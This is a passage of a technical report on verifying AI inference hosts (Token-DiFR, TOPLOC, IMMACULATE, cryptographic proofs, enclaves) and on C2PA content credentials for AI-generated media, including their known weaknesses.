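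Kernels are also only one part of a host's software. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler may split a long prompt into pieces, and the cache may reuse earlier work or discard it. Fixed kernels cannot make the output reproducible if the rest of the system gives them different inputs. Hosts also usually use different GPUs and programs, so a customer who compared hashes would fail every host whose set-up didn't match the customer's own.

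### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

Token-DiFR requires the host and the verifier (whoever does the check) to share a random seed, which is a number that software uses to generate a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. The customer should choose the seed, because a host that chose it could try many seeds and keep whichever answer it preferred.

The host uses these numbers to draw its tokens. vLLM and most other modern hosting programs use a method called Gumbel-Max. For every token *i* in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number *g*ᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It multiplies this noise by the temperature *T*, adds it to the logit *z*ᵢ, and picks the token with the largest total:

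chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Over many seeds, this method gives each token the same probability as the usual temperature formula. Once the seed is known, rounding errors in the logits are the only remaining source of variation.

The verifier feeds the question and the host's finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, each based on the words the host wrote before it. A single disagreement therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, as it would if the verifier wrote its own answer. If the host wrote "New York City" where the verifier would have written "Queens", the verifier still judges the next token as a continuation of "New York City". A model can also typically process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

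At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token that it would have picked, *v*. If the host claims a different token, *h*, the score is the gap between the two totals:

score = (*z*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*z*ₕ + *T* × *g*ₕ)

When the tokens match, the score is zero. Suppose the model is about to give the weight limit of the bridge, the temperature is 1, and there are three plausible tokens:

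| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "12" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "20" | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The verifier picks "12", even though "18" has the higher logit. A host that claims "18" scores 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and a host that claims "20" scores 2.5. Rounding errors can easily reverse the order of two nearly equal totals, but they rarely close a gap of 2.5. In honest runs of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.12. When Karvonen and colleagues stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, about one token in a hundred scored above 1.

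Many hosts also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. If the host claims a token that the verifier's copy excludes, the score would be infinite, so the method caps all scores. The verifier then averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the right model on trusted machines and finds a level that averages from those runs rarely exceed.

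### Which faults the test caught

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The reference version ran on vLLM with one Nvidia H200 GPU. The honest variations used A100 GPUs, four GPUs at once, or Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

The team then introduced one fault at a time. It stored the weights in 4 bits, stored the cache (the model's working memory of the text so far) in 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. It also simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and chose at random from the top few candidates.

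In most of the honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched the verifier's. The share fell to 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single A100 and to 95% with Hugging Face's software. Because most tokens in a text are easy to predict, 76% to 85% still matched with the wrong seed, and 92% or 93% matched with 4-bit weights. The test has to detect a small excess of mismatches, which is why it needs so many tokens.

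Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest model to check. When the honest runs included both types of GPU, the AUC for each fault was:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The test thus detects 4-bit weights from about a page of text. A stricter AUC, computed using only thresholds with less than 1% false positives, was 0.977 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000.

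The change in temperature was much harder to detect. Even with 10,000 tokens, the stricter measure was no better than chance, because the difference in scores between the A100 and H200 was larger than the effect of the temperature change. When the host and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. Mixed hardware caused little trouble for detection with the two smaller models.

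A simpler test, cross-entropy, did detect the temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It measures how improbable the host's tokens are on average and needs no seed. But it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, including quantization, and a dishonest host can evade it. Quantized models tend to choose slightly less probable tokens, and the host can offset this by lowering the temperature. When the team ran the 4-bit version of Llama at a temperature of 0.89, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the fault. The team recommends running several such scores side by side, since each takes little compute once the verifier has the logits.

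The way scores are averaged also affects whether rare bugs are detected. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average missed the bug when the choice was between the top two tokens, but an average of only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Such a test could have helped Anthropic find the fault that sometimes removed the most probable token. A developer can replay its own traffic automatically, without engineers reading the conversations.

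### Choosing what counts as honest

The Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B used the right model and settings but scored worse than the runs with the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the main results for this model because including them would have made the 8-bit cache hard to detect. They argue that the user must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. That is reasonable, but it means a host can fail because the verifier chose a narrow standard.

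The same issue arises with formal proofs of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on such proofs, stresses that a check that allows for numerical error must specify exactly what it accepts. For Token-DiFR, this would mean publishing the hardware, software and threshold with any accusation.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise from the formula and so the need for a shared seed. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each host and compared the average scores with those of four versions they ran themselves.

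Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit version and the version with an 8-bit cache, close to what Groq advertised. SiliconFlow's score was near that of the version with 8-bit weights, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The team does not claim that any of the five served a worse model.

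Token-DiFR can mistake a hidden instruction for a different model, as can tests that use only a host's answers. Nobody outside the five companies knows what they were running, so the trial could not measure how often the method is right. A dishonest host could also have passed by running the genuine model only for requests at a temperature of zero, and the verifier needs the seeds to check ordinary traffic.

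### Checking activations instead of words

When the host and verifier choose the same token, Token-DiFR gives no information about how close the decision was. A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before the logits, reveal much more but take up a lot of storage. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing the final activations for 100,000 requests to a large Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes.

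TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them less. The host encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of about 262,000. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its own largest activations with the host's. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

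In tests on three models, honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such mismatches. Running a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67, even when the prompt was just a short instruction to praise tacos. The check classified every run correctly. Ong and colleagues warn that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions is small, and that slight changes to the weights or prompt would be much harder to detect.

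Activation-DiFR, the second method in the DiFR paper, compresses the activations differently. The host and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*. The host multiplies its activations *a* by *P*, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight, and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations *a*′ and measures the distance:

*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pa*′‖

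The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random projections approximately preserve distances. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache equally well across different GPUs, the host had to send about 7 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 32 with TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so TOPLOC may have been tuned less than their own method.

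Neither method shows that the model wrote the text. Suppose the host uses a small model to write "The bridge takes lorries of up to 48 tonnes". The host then runs the large model over that sentence and sends the resulting activations with the answer. The verifier runs the large model over the same sentence, gets the same activations and accepts the answer. The match proves only that somebody ran the large model over the sentence. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this substitution.

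Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a host would still have to run the large model. But they also report that processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, so the host could still save money. Token-DiFR is better protected because the host's tokens must also fit the seed. A small model would often choose different tokens from the large model, and the large model's activations would not hide this. The team therefore suggests using both methods when the stakes are high.

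### What the verifier needs

All three methods require the weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. The verifier must also know exactly how the host draws its tokens. Hugging Face's software, for example, doesn't use Gumbel-Max, so the verifier needs a different score to check its output. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open models adopt one standard method and let customers set the seed.

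The paper does not test Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one then accepts or replaces them, which can double or triple the speed without changing the large model's token probabilities. The paper outlines a solution in which the host records how it arrived at each token and the verifier replays both models. Speculative decoding has many versions, and each may need its own procedure.

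Token-DiFR is also better at judging a host than at judging a single short answer. If an employee changed "18" to "48" in one reply, that token would probably get a high score. But in honest runs of Llama, the verifier's copy excluded about four of the host's tokens in every 10,000, so one bad token is weak evidence of tampering. Averaging also hides faults that affect only some requests. If a host used 4-bit weights for one request in ten, the average score would rise only a tenth as much as if it used them for every request, and the verifier might need up to a hundred times as many tokens to notice.

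When an answer passes, the verifier has good evidence that the named model wrote it with the agreed settings. The answer may still be wrong, because even a perfect replay reproduces the model's mistakes.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, criticize audits that rely on measured patterns because such audits generally lack formal guarantees and a host can adapt to them. They also point out that some hosts of reasoning models hide the reasoning but charge for every token of it, so a customer cannot tell whether the host reports the token count honestly. Token-DiFR can't check this count because it needs to see every token to replay the answer.

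Their own method similarly compares logits along the host's sequence of tokens, but it requires the host to prove cryptographically that it did the comparison correctly. Proving every answer would be far too slow, so the auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive. Suppose the host cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches only 1% of the bad answers, with no false alarms. Each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the host, so about 3,000 of them give a 95% chance of catching it. That number stays the same even if the host serves billions of requests a day.

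## Cryptographic proofs and enclaves: evidence that a computation was done as claimed

Customers of a closed model cannot replay an answer because they do not have the model's weights. They see only their inputs and the outputs they receive. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) identify this limited access as a main reason model substitution is hard to detect, and their results suggest that tests on outputs alone are unreliable. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that model equality testing fails when a host substitutes 20% of its answers or fewer. Guo and colleagues also cite the same study as evidence that such tests are weak against aggressive quantization.

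A host can offer stronger evidence by proving mathematically that a particular model produced the answer, or by running the model in an enclave, where the processor signs a record identifying the program. Proofs take far more computing than enclaves, but enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer.

### How a host can prove a computation without showing the weights

The host publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that works like a hash and fixes every weight without revealing any. When a question arrives, the host runs the model and records the intermediate numbers. It constructs a proof that these numbers follow from the question and the committed weights, and that the answer follows from the numbers. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

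Checking can be much faster than repeating the work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and a method that Freivalds published in 1977 tests such a product with a few random numbers. If the weights are *W*, the input is *X* and the host claims that their product is *Y*, the checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

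*W*(*Xr*) = *Yr*

Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and *X* has the rows (1, 2) and (5, 1). The correct product has the rows (17, 7) and (21, 6), but the host claims 9 instead of 6. With *r* = (1, 2), the left side is (31, 33) and the right side is (31, 39), so the checker notices the error. For large matrices, this check takes a small fraction of the work of a full multiplication. It can miss an error if *r* is unlucky, but the chance of that is negligible if the checker draws the entries of *r* from a huge range of numbers.

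This simple test requires the customer to have the weights. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the weights as a polynomial. The customer's software requests the polynomial's value at a random point, and the host proves that the value it returns matches the commitment. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host also mixes in random numbers so that the customer learns nothing about the weights from the values the host reveals.

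A commitment fixes a set of weights, but *Seal, Then Sample* points out that it does not tie them to a product name. If a host commits to a small model and sells it under the name of a large one, all its proofs will still pass. Someone the customer trusts has to confirm which model the commitment belongs to, especially when the host is also the developer.

Early systems proved every step of the computation, which was very slow. According to Song, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of a version of GPT-2 with only 81 million weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. A later system, zkGPT, reduced the time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds. FlashProve, published in 2026, can prove a run of a model with 400 billion weights, but few hosts would use it for every answer because it needs about 72 times as much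 GPU time as an ordinary service needs to process the prompt.

### Proving a random sample of answers

An auditor can instead ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random. If a host substitutes a share *f* of its answers and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the host substitutes 5% of its answers, 60 audits have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching it. If it substitutes only 0.5%, the chance falls to 26%.

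| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 60 audits catch at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 3% | 5,990 |

The number of audits needed is roughly three divided by the share of answers that are bad. This assumes that the host can't recognize the auditor's requests and that every audit of a bad answer exposes it. The second assumption is often false, because a substitute's computation can look close to the genuine one.

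In IMMACULATE, Guo and colleagues' system, the host publishes a hash of its model at full precision. With each answer, it sends a hash of the logits behind each choice of token, and it stores the data for a while, at a cost of about 1 kB per token. If the auditor then demands a proof, the host runs the full-precision model over the same tokens. A verified program confirms that the answer follows from the stored logits, and measures how far they are from the full-precision ones. One measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*:

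TV = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If one model gives "18" a probability of 73% and "12" the rest, while the other gives "18" 88%, the distance is 0.15. Rounding differences alone rarely produce such a gap. When the team ran Llama 3 70B in its normal 16-bit format, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of choices. The share rose to 1.7% when they used an 8-bit format and to 11% when they substituted the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

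The auditor flags an answer that has too many large gaps. Across four models and three sets of questions, this test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers. For the two models that the team replaced with smaller ones, it flagged between 42% and 99% of substituted answers. At the 1.3% rate, a host that used the 8-bit format for 5% of its answers would have less than a 4% chance of being caught in 60 audits. The auditor would need about 4,600 audits for a 95% chance of catching it.

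None of the honest answers in the tests triggered a flag. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 would, but they tested only a few thousand, so the estimate relies on a statistical model of rare events. To be safe, they suggest auditing 3,000 answers a day and rejecting the host only if more than three are flagged. At the rates used earlier (10% of answers bad, 1% of those exposed), a cheating host would average three flags a day. It would exceed the limit on about 35% of days, and almost certainly at least once in two weeks.

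Recording the logits reduced the host's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer on a GPU, which is practical if audits are rare. However, the prototype runs the comparison in an enclave on an Intel processor instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. There is therefore no proof size to report, and the auditor has to trust Intel, even though the paper presents the method as working without trusted hardware. The team did not test the method on inflated bills for hidden reasoning, but argues that the same check would expose them because the program also confirms the token count.

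### Proving a random sample of one computation

An audit of this kind provides evidence about a host, but a driver who reads "18 tonnes" wants evidence about that particular answer. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work of proving a single answer by dividing the computation into parts, roughly two for each layer of the model. The host commits to all the numbers that pass between the parts. A random draw then selects a few parts, and the host proves their arithmetic is correct. It must always prove the first and last parts, which connect the computation to the question and the answer.

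| Model | Parts proved | Time to commit and prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 27 | 28 s | 0.16 s | 0.9 MiB |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s | 1.8 MiB |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 26 MiB |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.3 MiB |

These figures come mostly from single runs, and the texts for TinyLlama and Llama 2 had at most eight tokens, fewer than the sentence about the bridge. The times exclude running the model, which took 13.5 hours for Llama 2 70B because the software was not optimized. Proving time depends mainly on the size of the model, so the team could prove twelve TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, or about 15 seconds each. But the twelve requests share one random draw, so they give only one chance to catch a cheating host.

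If someone changes "18" to "48" after the host has made the proof, the check of the last part fails. A false number inside the computation is much harder to catch. In the Llama 2 run, the draw selected three of the 161 inner parts, so a single false part had a 1.9% chance of selection. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting that part at least once. The paper also calculates that deterring a host that cares only about money would take a fine of at least 54 times its gain from cheating, even if an auditor checked every answer, and at least 537 times if the auditor checked one answer in ten.

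The host must not be able to influence the random draw that selects which parts of the computation to check. If the software derives the draw only from the host's commitments, a cheating host can slightly alter a false number, see which parts the new draw selects, and repeat until the draw misses the false parts. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test with GPT-2. To prevent these retries, someone else has to supply a random number after the host has made a single commitment that it cannot replace. The measured runs did not include this safeguard.

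The prototype is also not zero-knowledge. The customer can check a proof without the weights, but the proof may reveal something about them, so a developer could not yet rely on the prototype to keep a model secret. Both authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol commercially.

### The proven model and the live service

*Seal, Then Sample* also proves a different version of the model from the one a host would normally run. GPUs usually run language models in floating point, but the proof system uses whole numbers, so the team converted each model to a whole-number reference version. An early conversion of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored the signal passed between layers in only 12 bits. With about 24 bits, the converted model's most probable next token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard test text. In a smaller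 test with 16 prompts, only 31% of the eight-token continuations matched completely.

A host can therefore get around the proof, much as it could with TOPLOC, by having a cheap model answer the question about the bridge. If the reference version of the advertised model later gives the same answer, "18 tonnes", the host can prove that second run. So *Seal, Then Sample* does not treat a proof of a replay as evidence that the live service ran the same computation.

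An honest host can also be unable to prove its answer, because the proof fails if the live model chooses even one token that the reference version would not. An auditor who treated every missing proof as cheating would therefore accuse honest hosts, but ignoring missing proofs would let dishonest hosts refuse whenever an answer they had faked was selected for checking.

IMMACULATE also relies on a reference version, but the host must send the hash of its logits with the original answer, before it knows whether it will be audited. The later comparison allows for rounding differences. This commitment ties the audit more closely to what the host ran, though only statistically.

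Song, an independent researcher, instead wants to prove the numbers the live system produced. In FlashProve-Next, the host commits once to the deployed weights in their original format, along with any hidden prompts and the secret key used to draw tokens. While the model runs, software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. The host later commits to this record, and a random draw selects operations and tokens to check. For each selected operation, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and confirms that the recorded output falls within an agreed rounding allowance. Each check starts from recorded numbers, so rounding errors can't build up from one check to the next.

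A valid proof shows that the host has a record leading from the committed model to this answer. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation, weighted by the work each part takes, is outside the rounding allowance, and that less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song chose this loose standard because common ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, make nearly all of the computation incorrect. But a host that substituted 49% of the tokens in every answer could pass. Lowering both limits to 10% would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6.

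The 315 checks consist of 105 for processing the prompt, 105 for generating the answer and 105 for choosing tokens. If half of one group is bad, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵. The chance must be this small because a host could retry in secret until it got a favourable draw. Song calculates that even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the host's chance of success would stay below one in a trillion. If an outside party supplies the random number, 153 checks give a weaker guarantee of about one in a million.

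| Model | Random checks | Total time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 12.0 s | 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, faster version | 153 | 570 s | 10.8 s | 8 MiB |
| Qwen3-4B, faster version | 6 | 273 s | 7.2 s | 8 MiB |

The first row is for an answer of ten visible tokens after 116 tokens of hidden reasoning. The model took 3.84 seconds to produce it, and the proof took more than an hour. The faster version, which also ran on a larger GPU, still took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests that hosts prove at most 1% of their answers, so the chance of catching a faked answer again depends on how many are checked, as in random audits. The Qwen3-4B run used only two checks per group, so a host that faked half of one group would go undetected a quarter of the time.

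Song also tested only one component of a model with 30 billion weights. That proof took 1.49 seconds to make and 23 milliseconds to check, but it revealed the weights involved, and nothing connected it to the answer that the service returned. The argument that proofs leak nothing about the weights is unfinished for the faster version of the full system.

An honest host can also fail this test, and appear to be cheating, if it overlooks its software settings. By default, PyTorch, a widely used software library, allows some sums to be stored at lower precision. In one test of Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 results outside the allowance. Changing the settings fixed the problem and, in a separate test, reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

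FlashProve-Next doesn't establish when the computation took place either, and a host could produce the record after sending the answer. Song replies that producing it later would take at least as much work as running the model honestly, so the host would save nothing.

### Enclaves

An enclave can provide evidence about the program it is currently running. When the host loads a program into the enclave, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The measurement must include the model's weights, or a hash of them, to cover the model as well as the software. The customer then sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this number and the measurement.

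The customer's software checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, which states that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The random number shows that the statement is new. The software then compares the measurement with the value published for the approved program and model. If they match, the customer knows what the enclave loaded without having to see the weights. However, someone still needs to have inspected the program and confirmed that the published value is right.

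The answer must also come from the attested enclave. A dishonest host could run the approved model on one machine, show its attestation to customers, and answer their questions with a cheaper model on another. To prevent this, the program can create a secret key inside the enclave and include the matching public key in the attestation. It then signs each answer with the secret key, which links the answer to the attested program.

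Enclaves add far less overhead than proofs. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on an Nvidia H100 GPU and, according to Song, found that throughput fell by 15.4% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 2.9% when it handled 64 at once. Guo and colleagues cite another study that found a loss of about 20% on the same type of GPU. They object that only certain Nvidia GPUs offer this protection, so hosts that use other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would have to rebuild much of their infrastructure.

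The customer must also trust the manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to keep the chip's internal software free of exploitable faults. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from an enclave, including the keys used for attestation, and then sign false attestations. Manufacturers have generally answered that their enclaves are not designed to resist people with physical access to the machine. That exclusion matters here because the host under suspicion usually has such access or rents the server from a company that does.

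## Content Credentials: signed records attached to media files

Proofs and attestations help the customer who sent the request. Someone who sees an AI-generated picture on a website never dealt with the host, so any evidence about the picture must be attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for this. Software that follows it attaches a signed record, called a manifest or a Content Credential, that describes how the file was made and later changed.

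The standard works for images, video, sound and some documents, but hardly for plain text. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that text can carry a signed record only in formats with room for metadata, such as PDF and Office files. If someone copies "The bridge takes lorries of up to 18 tonnes" from a signed PDF into a web page, the record is not copied with it.

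### One picture from generator to website

Suppose an employee of the website for drivers needs a picture for its page about the bridge and asks an AI image generator for a lorry crossing a stone bridge. The generator makes a JPEG file and attaches a manifest. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the manifest has three parts. The assertions are separate statements about the file, the claim refers to each assertion by its hash, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim.

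Two assertions are compulsory. One lists the actions that produced the file. For a new picture the first action is "created", and it comes with the time, the name of the software and a field called digitalSourceType, which tells other programs whether AI made the picture. The field takes its values from a list kept by IPTC, a standards body for the news media:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model made the whole picture |
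| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model changed or enhanced existing material |
| compositeSynthetic | The picture combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

The generator enters the first value. It can also record the model's name, the prompt and the random seed, although C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data.

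The other required assertion is the hard binding, a hash of the file's contents. If a forger changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash. If the forger then updates the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim invalidates the signature, which the forger can't remake without the secret key.

The employee now opens the picture in a photo editor and uses its AI tool to remove a road sign from the background. The old hash no longer matches the picture, so the editor adds a second manifest. Its first action is "opened", with a link to a description of the original picture, which C2PA calls an ingredient. The next action is "edited", with the second value in the table. The editor can also record where the change was made. C2PA's example records a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels from which an AI tool removed a tree. The editor then computes a new hard binding and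 signs the new claim with its own key.

The first manifest stays in the file, but the pixels it described are gone, so nobody can recompute its hash from the edited picture. According to C2PA (2025), the editor checks each ingredient when adding it and stores the result in the new manifest. A later reader has to trust that the editor did this properly.

When the website publishes the picture, a reader can upload it to a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the signer's certificate back to the authority that issued it. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the possible results. "Valid" means the record and the file are intact, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer's certificate also comes from an authority on the trust list. The validator may also find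 no record.

A trusted result is good evidence that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since the last signature, and that the software or device named in the certificate signed these statements. A signed statement can still be false.

### Files without a record

Anyone can remove a manifest, with or without harmful intent. C2PA states that the standard offers no protection against complete removal, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file among the actions that remove it.

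Few pictures have a C2PA record, or manifest, in the first place. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* tracks the images that its crawler fetches, and by July 2026 it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845, or 0.22%. The share in May was 0.09%, but there are too few cases to infer much about the trend. C2PA advises people to be cautious with files that lack a valid record. At this rate, the advice would apply to about 998 pictures in every 1,000, most of which have nothing wrong with them.

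Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached a record to a photograph only if someone had edited it with AI, as PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported. An untouched photograph from such a phone looks the same to a validator as an AI picture whose record somebody has removed.

Platforms also differ in which records they read. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram recognized some images from Meta AI as AI-generated but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI had labeled the images using the IPTC field in unsigned metadata, and IPTC concludes that the other three platforms do not check that field. OpenAI and Google's Gemini put the same information in C2PA manifests, so a platform needs to read both formats to recognize images from all three companies.

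In a smaller example, Young and colleagues shared one picture, made with Microsoft Designer and carrying a manifest, on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the C2PA icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user chose to disclose the use of AI. One picture isn't enough to establish how often a platform fails, and a missing label could mean either that the platform deleted the manifest or that it kept the manifest without showing it. TikTok has since taken a larger part in developing the standard by joining C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

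### Signed records that mislead

A forger can also produce a valid record that doesn't mention that AI made the picture. Suppose someone takes a screenshot of the AI picture of the bridge, which removes both manifests, and opens it in an ordinary photo editor that signs its output. The editor accurately records that it opened a picture of unknown origin and cropped it. The new record passes because the standard does not treat an ingredient without a manifest as an error.

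Making an AI image look like a photograph is harder, because the forger needs a camera's signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam Horshack got one by using a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so validators should have stopped accepting it. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, although both had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

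The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, out of concern for privacy. A validator that does check must query the issuing authority about the specific certificate, which can reveal to the authority that someone is examining a file signed with it. The standard forbids the usual alternative, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloaded lists would protect readers' privacy better than these queries.

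C2PA recommends that the signing software instead fetch the certificate's status when it signs and include it in the manifest. This can show that nobody had revoked the certificate by that day, but it can't reflect a theft that the owner discovers a month later. The standard allows someone to add a newer status, but a forger has no reason to do so.

Dates are another weak point. Many manifests include a timestamp from an outside service, which signs a statement that the signature existed at that time. Golaszewski and colleagues modelled the protocol mathematically and found that the camera and the validator can have different timestamps for the same picture. The timestamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this to a picture, and validators displayed the altered date without a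 warning. If the timestamping service is honest, the new date should be later than the real one, so the most likely abuse is passing off an old picture, such as one of a flooded bridge, as new.

Revocation is also harder to handle fairly without reliable timestamps. If a signing key were stolen, they would let a validator safely reject what was signed after the theft while still accepting the owner's earlier photographs.

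Under the standard, the signer can leave parts of a file unprotected by excluding certain bytes from the hash, for example so that a photographer can later delete the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excluded the GPS coordinates. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in one of the phone's photographs, and a conforming validator accepted the file and displayed the false location.

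A genuine record can also fail validation. The team found a picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a signature that stops working after 12 months is of limited use. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted timestamp, which keeps the record valid for longer, but someone must remember to add it before the certificate expires.

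### The conformance programme and its critics

C2PA launched its conformance programme in June 2025 to approve the products that make records, the validators that read them and the authorities that issue certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. For products that make records, the certificate authority examines evidence about the design and current state of the software or device, then writes a security level into the certificate, so a validator can in principle treat a signature from a well-protected server differently from one made on a laptop.

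C2PA calls approval an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme certifies products largely on what companies report about themselves, without examining the source code or how the product works. They studied version 0.1 of the programme, which may have improved since. Still, two approved validators gave opposite results for the Nikon image, which is hard to reconcile with C2PA's description.

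Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets neither of its two stated security goals, detecting changes to the record and detecting changes to the protected parts of the file. Much of that conclusion depends on revocation, because someone with a stolen key can sign anything. The team does not claim to have broken the hashes or signatures. Without a key, a forger cannot change the pixels of a properly signed picture without invalidating the signature. The team advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures for now. It says that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of its concerns.

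### Manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

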